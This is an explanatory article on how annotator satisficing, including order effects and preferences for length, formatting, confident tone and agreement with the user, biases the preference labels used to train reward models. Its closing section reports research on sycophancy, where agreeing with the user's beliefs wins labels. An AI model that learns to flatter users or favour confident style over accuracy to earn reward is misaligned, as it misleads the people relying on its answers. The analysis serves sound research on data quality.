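# Satisficing by preference annotators and its effect on learned rewards

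## What preference labels are and what satisficing means

Satisficing means giving an answer that seems acceptable instead of doing the work needed to find the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the concept in 1956. Since 1987, survey researchers have used it to explain why people answering questionnaires choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question proposes, or tick the same box all the way down a page.

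AI developers depend on similar answers from annotators, people they pay to compare responses written by language models. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which of two responses an annotator chose for a prompt. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train a language model to earn high scores. An annotator who takes shortcuts to save effort may therefore affect how the language model behaves. Survey researchers have studied such shortcuts in experiments for decades, but there is much less direct evidence from preference data.

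### From one comparison to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of the task, which NVIDIA used to build a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. The annotator reads a conversation between a user and an assistant, then two replies to the last message, each from a different model. The annotator picks one of six verdicts ("slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either reply) or marks both replies as invalid, and writes a reason of one or two sentences. Conversations averaged about 2,600 characters and replies about 1,700, so reading everything once meant reading about a thousand words of English, before any checking. Annotators could search the internet to verify facts but could not use language models.

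Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, averaged and rounded them, and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. It kept tied pairs in the dataset but did not train reward models on them.

Other projects use different forms. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared pairs of long research reports and could not mark a tie. They also gave a short reason, which was used only for auditing. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and could leave the notes blank. These details determine which shortcuts annotators can take. Someone who has not read closely can easily choose "about the same", but has to pick a side if the form lacks that option.

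To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that an annotator chooses $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The difference between the two scores is the reward gap, measured in log-odds. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that $A$ wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The reward model is normally a language model whose output layer produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid x)$ summed over all the labels. The sum depends only on the gaps and not on how the annotator reached each choice, so a choice made in five seconds counts as much as one that took fifteen minutes.

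The last stage trains the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For mathematics and some programming, a program can check the answer, so no annotator is needed. Human preferences still supply the signal for outputs that no program can check, such as an engaging story, an example given by Wang and colleagues.

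Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling several annotators recovers the truth when they disagree. Satisficing mostly threatens the second assumption, because the annotator could have formed a preference but didn't bother.

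### The work an annotator can skip

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, recommend this scheme to people who collect labels for AI. The table applies the four steps to comparing two responses.

| Step | In a survey | In a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understand the question and the answer choices | Read the conversation, the guidelines and both responses; work out what the user wanted |
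| Retrieval | Search memory for relevant information | Recall or look up facts that bear on the responses' claims |
| Integration | Combine that information into an answer | Weigh, say, a wrong date in one response against muddled organisation in the other |
| Mapping | Fit the answer to the choices on offer | Turn the judgment into a side and a strength |

People can go back a step. Reading the second response may change what an annotator takes the prompt to be asking.

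Survey answer choices are usually a few words long, whereas preference annotators compare whole texts, of nearly three hundred words each in NVIDIA's data. Understanding the texts is therefore much of the work, and annotators can save the most effort by reading carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues found what looks like an instance in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. One person saw the same failed response twice, a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and scored it 1 one time and 47 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues interpreted the 47 as a sign of careless reading.

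Even annotators who have done everything else properly can differ in mapping their judgments onto the response scale. In NVIDIA's data, one vendor's annotators mostly answered "better" for one side or the other, while another vendor's annotators clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trains its annotators to commit themselves, though the second vendor's prompts, which were multilingual, may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

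### Krosnick's theory

The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin brought Simon's concept into survey research in 1987, and Krosnick gave the theory its standard form in 1991. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) sets out its main claims. Some respondents carefully go through all four steps, which Krosnick calls optimizing. Others tire of the effort and, in Krosnick's words, "are likely to compromise their standards and expend less energy instead".

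Satisficing is a matter of degree. In weak satisficing, people still go through every step of answering, but less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, they skip steps, typically retrieval and integration, and settle for an answer that looks defensible, or for any answer. Weak and strong satisficing are regions on a continuum that starts at optimizing, with no sharp boundary between them.

Krosnick listed two response strategies under weak satisficing: choosing the first acceptable option, which produces order effects (changes in the answer caused by the position of the options), and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with assertions. Under strong satisficing, he listed endorsing the status quo, giving every item in a set of questions the same rating, saying "don't know", and choosing at random, which he calls mental coin-flipping.

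Most of these strategies have a recognisable form in preference annotation. An annotator may read the first response, find it fine and only glance at the second. Giving every item the same rating becomes same-side clicking, which means repeatedly choosing the response in the same position. "Don't know" becomes "about the same" where the scale has that option. Acquiescence is the exception, because a comparison contains no statement for the annotator to agree with. Annotators may also choose by a surface cue, such as length, which they can see without checking content. This strategy rarely appears in surveys.

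Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts and colleagues give the relation as a ratio:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

Dividing difficulty by the product of ability and motivation implies that the effect of each condition depends on the others, which a simple list of the conditions does not. Suppose difficulty doubles from 1 to 2. If ability times motivation equals 2, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. If the product is only 0.5, the ratio rises from 2 to 4, an increase four times as large. The ratio isn't a literal probability, since it can exceed 1. Hard questions should therefore increase satisficing most among people with low ability or motivation, and a study can test for that pattern separately from the effect of each condition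 alone.

### How far annotation is like a survey

Eckman and colleagues note that an annotation page looks like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of closed answer choices, and that it may ask for a fact or an opinion. But a survey asks a person many different questions and ends when the questions run out, whereas annotators see long runs of similar items and often continue until they decide to stop. Another difference they list is that surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while annotators usually judge something else, although which response is most helpful is partly a matter of taste.

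Surveys and preference labels also have different purposes. A survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance. Preference labels are used to train a model to predict the labels of items nobody has judged. If annotators' shortcuts follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern and apply it to new responses.

Some of these differences should make annotators less prone to satisficing than survey respondents. Annotators see both responses on the screen, so they have less to recall, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete outputs can be a more direct task than stating an abstract preference. But the repetition in annotation should make satisficing more likely, since survey respondents tend to stop differentiating between items in long runs of near-identical ones.

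A few labelling experiments hint at how well survey findings transfer, though none of them used paired preferences. Eckman and colleagues report one in which annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Annotators flagged more tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens than when they shared one, as survey research on tick-all-that-apply questions predicts. Models trained on the separate-screen labels also did better on several metrics. In another experiment, half the annotators had a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% chose it and the distribution of labels did not change, so the experiment did not support survey researchers' worry that such a button invites satisficing.

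### Does the theory hold up?

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared the quality of survey answers between groups or conditions. Of the 78 articles that examined task difficulty, 58 found a statistically significant effect, as did 39 of the 57 that examined motivation and 39 of the 64 that examined ability. In 32 of the 141 articles, none of the three had any effect. Combined effects, the distinctive part of the formula, appeared less often, in 32 of the 64 articles that looked at more than one condition and could have tested for them.

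The evidence also varies greatly by shortcut. For order effects, 22 articles found more of them under the conditions Krosnick named and 6 found fewer. The split was 24 to 8 for "don't know" answers and 8 to 6 for acquiescence. For giving every item the same rating it was 15 to 12, which is close to no support. That last result matters because clicking the same side every time is the closest equivalent in annotation. Someone who clicks the left-hand response forty times in a row may well be satisficing, but the survey literature gives little reason to expect this mainly where the task is hard or motivation is poor.

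Evidence that motivation affects satisficing was weak from the start. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed a question from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American interview survey, in which people rated the importance of thirteen qualities in a child. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating. As the theory predicts, less educated respondents gave less varied ratings (the correlation between education and the spread of a person's ratings was .25). But parents, who presumably care more about the topic, varied their ratings no more than people without children.

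Evidence on the effect of ability is also mixed, and poor measurement may explain part of this. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* tracked panel members across several surveys and found that neither age nor education consistently predicted their shortcuts. The experiment in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, with students and members of a paid survey website, reported effects of difficulty and motivation but none of ability. Age and education are crude stand-ins for mental ability, but *Personality and Survey Satisficing* (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith, 2023) reports that 59 of the 64 earlier studies of ability relied on such stand-ins.

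Sturgis and Brunton-Smith measured ability with tests of memory, verbal fluency and arithmetic, taken by nearly 37,000 people in Britain. With education, age, sex and political interest held constant, one extra point on their ability scale lowered the odds of being among the heaviest users of "don't know" by about a third, of the midpoint of rating scales by about a quarter, and of identical ratings by only 8%. They also found that conscientious and agreeable people used most of these shortcuts less, which they count as evidence that motivation affects satisficing.

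Satisficing doesn't necessarily increase with practice, either. For *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) surveyed members of a German online panel six times. They found satisficing in every wave, and its extent didn't change over time, regardless of respondents' ability or motivation. However, more than a third of the respondents had dropped out by the last wave, and those who left may have been the least motivated.

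A deeper problem with nearly all of this evidence is that researchers seldom observe satisficing directly and instead infer it from answer patterns. Turner, Sturgis and Martin (2015) found that two kinds of answer treated as signs of satisficing took respondents longer than other answers, which is hard to reconcile with saving effort. Piesch and Keusch (2025), in *Assessing response quality in surveys*, ask whether the usual indicators reflect a single behaviour. Roberts and colleagues complain that researchers who find no effect tend to conclude that nobody was satisficing, not that the theory is wrong. That reasoning makes the theory impossible to disprove. Still, the survey evidence on order effects and "don't know" answers leans clearly towards the theory, and difficulty is the best supported of the three conditions.

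The closest test in AI feedback data measured inconsistency rather than satisficing itself. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and tried to predict who would rate similar prompts differently. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the inconsistency. If satisficing caused much of it, the people who satisficed were not an easily recognisable type.

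### Satisficing, disagreement and ignorance

A label that looks wrong to a second annotator may have nothing to do with effort. Two people can read both responses closely and still disagree because, in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would probably make the same choice again a week later. An annotator may also work hard on comparing two legal arguments and pick the worse one for lack of legal training.

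A label is a case of satisficing if the annotator skipped work that they had the means to do and that might have changed the label, even when the choice happens to be right. Honest disagreement is different because it would remain after the extra work. Ignorance would also remain, unless the annotator could have looked up the answer, and the remedy is to find someone who knows. NVIDIA, for example, recruited people with relevant degrees or work experience for its science and programming comparisons. The categories do overlap, since low ability is one of Krosnick's conditions for satisficing, and someone who can't follow a proof has every reason to give up and choose the neater-looking one. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question, are a separate case because more work might not have produced a preference.

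In practice developers often cannot tell these apart. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreement, reasoning that either the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. These are opposite explanations, but they handled both cases the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues reject the idea that inattention accounts for most inconsistency, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. This is reasonable evidence against general carelessness but weaker evidence against weak satisficing, since a person can be alert enough to pass a check and still skim.

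Even repeated judgments don't settle whether annotators are satisficing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we assume for simplicity that every choice has only two options, careful annotators would reach that figure if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.4, so that they chose the better response 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But so would annotators who judged 36% of the pairs with perfect consistency and chose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). Most preference datasets don't allow even this check, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

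## How the order of two responses affects the choice

Survey researchers distinguish primacy effects, which favour the first option, from recency effects, which favour the last. Primacy effects are typical when people read the options, and recency effects when they hear them.

### Why reading and hearing differ

Krosnick and Alwin (1987) offered an explanation in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. People who read a list can think about the first option for as long as they like. It becomes their standard for judging the rest, and they tend to think of reasons for choosing it rather than reasons against. The later options get less thought because people's minds are still busy with the earlier ones. Someone who is satisficing may stop at the first acceptable option.

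On the telephone, the interviewer reads the second option before the listener has had time to think about the first. The longest pause usually comes after the last option, so people think about that one most, and it is also the freshest in their memory. People who look for reasons in favour of an option and stop early are therefore more likely to choose the first option on paper but the last one on the phone.

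In the 1984 General Social Survey, Krosnick and Alwin experimentally tested the prediction for options that people read. Interviewers handed people a card listing thirteen qualities of a child and asked which three were most desirable. The card had the usual order for 905 people and the reverse order for 446. When honesty was third on the card, 66% of people chose it, compared with 48% when it was eleventh. Good manners fell from 26% at the top of the card to 10% at the bottom, and from fifth to eleventh place in popularity. The effects were generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as satisficing theory predicts. People who saw the usual order were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin thought this difference had probably made the effect look smaller.

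When the interviewers then asked for the three least desirable qualities, order made almost no difference. By then people knew the list, and it was three items shorter. Annotators are rarely this familiar with their options, because nearly every pair contains two new texts.

Choices alone can't show whether people neglected the later options or read them and liked them less. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, tracked people's eyes during a web survey and found that they looked longer at the first few options in a list than at the last few. Kaminska and Foulsham (2013), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face, Web and SAQ Modes*, report that about 10% of people in that study never looked at the last two items in a list of twelve qualities of a child, and that 75–80% skipped at least one option on various questions. People who spent more time on the first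 half of a list were also more likely to choose from it. This is the most direct survey evidence that primacy comes from saving effort, although people may also look longer at an option because they already favour it.

The best survey evidence on choices between two options comes from telephone polls. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments in Gallup polls, with an average of 853 people in each. On average, an option's share of answers was 2.2 percentage points higher when it came last. This advantage for the last option, called recency, was statistically significant in 19% of the experiments, while the opposite effect, primacy, was significant in under 2%. Recency was stronger when questions were hard to understand, when the options were complete sentences rather than words or phrases,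 and when the wording encouraged people to hear all the options before starting to judge them.

Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, complained of many apparently inconsistent results and of theories that did not specify when to expect primacy or recency. Their model adds the plausibility of the options as a factor. Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, summarise its predictions. When people read the options, they think most about the first one, which makes them more likely to choose it if their thoughts are favourable and less likely if they are not. A bad first option should therefore produce recency even when people read the options. Höhne and Lenzner also point to earlier studies that found order effects in short, simple questions, so difficulty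 can't be the whole explanation.

### Two long texts side by side

Because annotators read the responses, satisficing theory most obviously predicts primacy, a bias toward the first response. Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy mainly in long lists where several options seem almost equally suitable. A pair is the shortest possible list, but each response may be hundreds of words long, so skipping most of the second one saves far more effort than skipping the last line of a survey card.

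Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, recorded the eye movements of ten people who chose between two written descriptions of a patient's health, set side by side. The participants looked slightly longer at the description on the left. This is limited evidence about where people look when they compare two chatbot responses, because the sample was very small and the descriptions were far more uniform than chatbot responses.

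Recency is plausible too. Krosnick and Alwin considered memory irrelevant when people have the options in front of them on a card, because they can reread a short phrase at a glance. An annotator who has just finished the second of two 300-word responses can also look back at the first, but a satisficer avoids the work of rereading. The annotator may then compare a fresh impression of the second response with a faded one of the first, as a telephone respondent does. A comparison task also tells people to judge only after seeing both options, and Holbrook and colleagues found more recency with questions that led people to wait in this way. If both responses are poor, the model of Schwarz and colleagues also predicts recency, because the annotator will have thought most about the faults of the first.

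The layout of the page may also matter. In an experiment with 84 people, Höhne and Lenzner found small order effects on agree–disagree scales, which were more likely when the answers ran down the page than across it. Scales differ from pairs of responses, because someone who has seen "agree strongly" can guess the remaining labels without reading them. In the small study by Kaminska and Foulsham, people given a printed card in an interview sometimes read the answers from bottom to top. An annotator may also depart from the expected order by starting with the shorter response, wherever it is on the screen.

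Satisficing theory can explain a bias toward either the first or the second response, so finding one is only weak support for the theory. Annotators who skip no work can also favor the second response (a recency effect) because human memory is limited. Better support would be a bias that grows as the texts get harder or the annotators less motivated.

### Measurements in people comparing AI responses

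*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a lean toward the second response in data that NVIDIA collected to train reward models. The team pooled the annotators' judgments as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to a tie. More than 7,000 pairs had a winner, so a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. Among those pairs, the second response led by 6.5 percentage points, about three times the average recency effect in the Gallup experiments.

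Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written the second response more often. The second explanation remains possible because nobody made sure that each model appeared equally often in both positions. Annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response separately, and they rated the second response higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first higher in 33.9%. These ratings suggest that the second responses were better, but the order may have affected the ratings too, because the same annotators gave them just before choosing.

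Most of the second response's extra wins were narrow. "Slightly better" verdicts favoured it by 18.5% to 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. This suggests that annotators chose by position when they saw little difference, because we would expect many of the extra wins to be clear if stronger models had often come second. The evidence is weak, however, since a model that is only a little better would also win narrowly.

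NVIDIA left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences, but this may also have encouraged them to break ties by position. Krosnick and Alwin noted that when people can't answer "don't know" in a survey, some pick the first or last option merely because of its position.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) ranked 30 language models in ten Indian languages, using a task much like the one used to collect preference data for training. Workers read two responses on a smartphone, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Each model appeared equally often as response A and response B, so a preference for one position would have shown up in the totals. Watts and colleagues found no particular preference for either.

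They also showed 10% of the pairs again with the responses swapped, and on average the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. (Showing the same person a swapped pair can also serve as a check on that individual.) Each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which hides much of the inconsistency of individuals. If there were no ties and each person picked the better response 86% of the time, one person would give the same answer to both versions of a pair only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76), but the majority of three would do so 90% of the time. Voting would not remove a preference for one position that all three shared, so the balanced totals are better evidence against a large order effect.

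*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested human judges as well as AI ones. In the human test, 75 crowdworkers judged 750 pairs of responses in both orders. The study measured how often they chose the first response both times and how often they chose the second both times. The larger rate for humans was 20%, compared with about 25% for random clicking and 32% for Vicuna, a small language model acting as judge.

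When annotators judge each pair in both orders, inconsistency alone can lead them to pick the first position both times in a fifth of pairs. Suppose they have no preference for either position and pick the better response 72% of the time. In 0.72 × 0.28 = 20% of pairs, they will choose the better response when it comes first and the worse one when that comes first, and so pick the first position twice. They will pick the second position twice equally often. An order effect would appear as a difference between the two rates, so the larger rate alone doesn't show one.

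### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

To see what an order effect does to the training data, we can add a position term $g$ to the Bradley–Terry formula. If $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ is the true reward gap and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then

$$P(A \succ B \mid A \text{ first}) = \sigma(d + g), \qquad P(A \succ B \mid A \text{ second}) = \sigma(d - g)$$

A positive $g$ means primacy and a negative $g$ means recency. With two equally good responses and $g = 0.5$, annotators choose the first 62% of the time. The same $g$ matters much less when the gap is 3. Annotators then choose the better response 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% of the time when it comes second.

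This helps explain why the human studies differ. Many of PARIKSHA's pairs must have had an obvious winner, because its models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that did poorly in every language. At a gap of 3, an annotator with no order effect would choose the same response in both orders 91% of the time, and one with $g = 0.5$ would do so 90% of the time, so a consistency test on such pairs can hardly detect a moderate order effect. PARIKSHA's workers could also declare a tie when they saw no difference, whereas NVIDIA's annotators had to choose a side. The lean in NVIDIA's data may also come partly from the models. The results are all compatible with a small order effect in close comparisons, though none proves it.

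A constant $g$ is a simplification. If annotators use position mainly to break ties, as the narrow wins in HelpSteer2-Preference suggest, $g$ is larger for close pairs than for clear ones. But a constant $g$ is enough to show why the way a developer arranges the responses matters. Suppose the true gap is 1, $g = 0.5$, and a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores position, to a large number of labels.

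| Placement of the better response | How often it wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no order effect | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Always in the favoured position | 81.8% | 1.50 |
| Always in the other position | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| Random | 72.0% | 0.94 |

The fitted gap is the log-odds of the better response's winning rate. For random order, that rate is the average of 81.8% and 62.2%, or 72.0%, and ln(0.720/0.280) = 0.94. This is below the true gap of 1 because the logistic curve flattens as it rises. The favoured position raises the winning rate by nearly 9 points, but the other position lowers it by nearly 11. A recency bias of the same strength gives the same result, so the developer doesn't need to know which position the annotators favour.

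Fixed placement can also give the worse response the higher score. If the better response leads by only 0.3 but always appears in the unfavoured position, the other position's advantage of 0.5 makes the fitted gap 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. This could happen if a developer always showed the new model's response second, because annotators who tend to choose the later response would make the new model look better than it is. The reward model scores each response separately, without information about its position, but it could still learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing.

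When the order is random, the better response wins more than half of the time on average, whatever the order effect $g$. The order effect still makes the fitted gap between the responses smaller than the true gap, but a small effect changes it very little. If position caused the whole lean in HelpSteer2-Preference and every pair had a true gap of 1, $g$ would be about −0.17, and the fitted gap would shrink by less than 1%. With a very strong order effect of $g = 2$, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.45.

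Krosnick and Alwin noted the same limit in surveys, where randomising the order turns the effect into random error but leaves individual answers distorted. In the example with $g = 0.5$, annotators pick the worse response 28.0% of the time instead of 26.9%, and randomising the order doesn't correct those labels.

Randomizing the order of two responses does not make up for careless reading. An annotator who skims whichever response comes second will miss some of its errors. With random order, this happens equally often to good and bad responses, so neither gains an advantage from its position. But a response without errors loses part of the lead that a careful reader would have given it, so the reward model learns to give accuracy less weight than the annotator would have after reading both responses properly.

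## Choosing by length, format and confident tone

Randomising the order of two responses does not correct for a preference for long, tidy or confident ones, because a response keeps these qualities in either position. These qualities are also part of the text that the reward model scores, so if annotators choose by them, the model can learn to reward them directly.

Annotators can judge some parts of a response much faster than others. They can see at a glance which response is longer and which has headings, and can tell from a quick read which one sounds confident or takes the user's side. But they have to search to check a date, and run code to find out whether it works. An annotator in a hurry can compare the features that are quick to judge and assume that the rest is just as good. This is weak satisficing, because the annotator still reads and compares both responses but skips the slow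 checks. The shortcut is hard to notice because it often leads to the right choice, since a detailed and well-organised response is often the better one.

Survey research offers little help with this shortcut, so the evidence comes from people judging AI responses.

### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They hired native English speakers through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group marked each response for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated that a refusal to answer lowered the quality score by 0.95 points and a formatting error by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it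 by only 0.35 and a misstatement of something in the prompt by 0.21.

These numbers fit the idea that errors count for less when they take longer to find, but people may mind a refusal more than a wrong fact. The participants also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and unreliable marks tend to shrink an estimated effect.

A second experiment varied the tone directly. For 1,500 new responses, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions, for example to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and unsure. They also checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

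| Hidden instruction | Marked by participants | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive responses contained factual errors twice as often as cautious ones, yet participants marked such errors less than a third as often. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, but misstatements of the prompt followed the same pattern. Technical language misled participants less. They marked factual errors about as often in technical responses (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%), and the researchers found fewer errors in the technical responses (18.6% against 25.0%).

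Participants were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical participant spent less than three minutes on each pair. In those minutes they had to read a prompt and two responses and check each response for seven kinds of error, which left little time for searching.

However, most participants were paying attention. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced one response with an answer to a different prompt, and participants rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response and let it influence their answers about specific errors.

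More assertive responses also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Cautious responses may have deserved some of their low scores, because the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues add that people may have found a response assertive because they thought it was good.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. For programming, Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who studied ChatGPT's answers to software questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

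### Length and layout

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring length reproduces about 57% of human labels in two datasets. The estimate comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, in which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to pick the response in each pair that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The model made a choice in about 97% of pairs. Those choices matched the human label 57.1% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' responses and vote for one, and 57.7% of the time in PRISM. The rule therefore relies on a model's opinion of what is too long, not on a word count.

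If some annotators always chose the longer response and the rest ignored length, the first group would have to supply 14% of labels for the longer response to be chosen in 57% of pairs (0.14 + 0.86/2 = 0.57). But the figure would also be 57% if nobody used length as a shortcut and the longer response was better in 57% of pairs.

The match also varies widely between datasets. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that picks the longer response but makes no choice in some pairs, such as those of equal length.

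| Human labels | Rule | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini picks the "overly lengthy" response | 52.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o-mini picks the "overly lengthy" response | 57.1% |
| PRISM | GPT-4o-mini picks the "overly lengthy" response | 57.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Pick the longer response | 52.4% |
| MT-Bench | Pick the longer response | almost 70% |

MT-Bench annotators chose the longer answer much more often than the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Differences between the models are a likelier explanation than greater reliance on length, since most of the MT-Bench annotators were graduate students with expertise in the subject. MT-Bench compares six models of very different strength, including GPT-4. If the stronger models wrote longer answers, careful annotators would choose the longer answer too.

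Two other analyses also found small effects of length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses were on average about three words longer than rejected ones. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that people preferred the longer response in 52.9% of test pairs. An earlier version of that analysis used only 500 pairs and found that the rejected responses were longer, so a small sample can easily show the wrong direction.

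In PARIKSHA, the study of ten Indian languages, Watts and colleagues found that people's slight preference for the longer response grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words and then declined. They suspect that some of the longest responses contained gibberish. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that quality scores rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves. People who favor longer responses in this way still notice obvious faults.

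Lists predict the human label better than length does, although fewer pairs differ in their use of lists than in length. When GPT-4o-mini picked the response with a numbered list, it matched 62% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, 72% in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval. This rule applied to 46%, 18% and 12% of the pairs, respectively.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a newer model to compare the responses in 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs on many traits. They measured how well each trait predicted the votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If every pair differed in a trait, a score of 0.16 would mean that the vote matched it 58% of the time, close to the earlier figure for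 length. The lower score for correctness doesn't necessarily mean that voters cared less about facts than about formatting, because a trait scores low if few pairs differ in it, and in many pairs both responses may have been correct.

Chatbot Arena uses its votes to rank models, so a preference for style can move a model up the leaderboard. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and found that the ranking changed when they controlled for length and Markdown formatting. The usual way to do this is to add a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula, much like the position term $g$:

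$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their responses, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that difference affects votes. Suppose the models are equally strong, but A writes longer responses and $\gamma z = 0.3$. A then wins 57% of the votes, so an ordinary ranking puts it ahead, while a ranking that controls for style rates the two models equally.

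A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), added emoji count and emotional tone to the controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. These controls can show that votes correlate with style, but not why. If a model's longer responses win because they contain more useful information, the controls may attribute those wins to length. The Arena team cautions that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

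### Agreement with the user

An annotator can usually tell whether a response agrees with the user long before learning whether the user is right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. It then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful responses.

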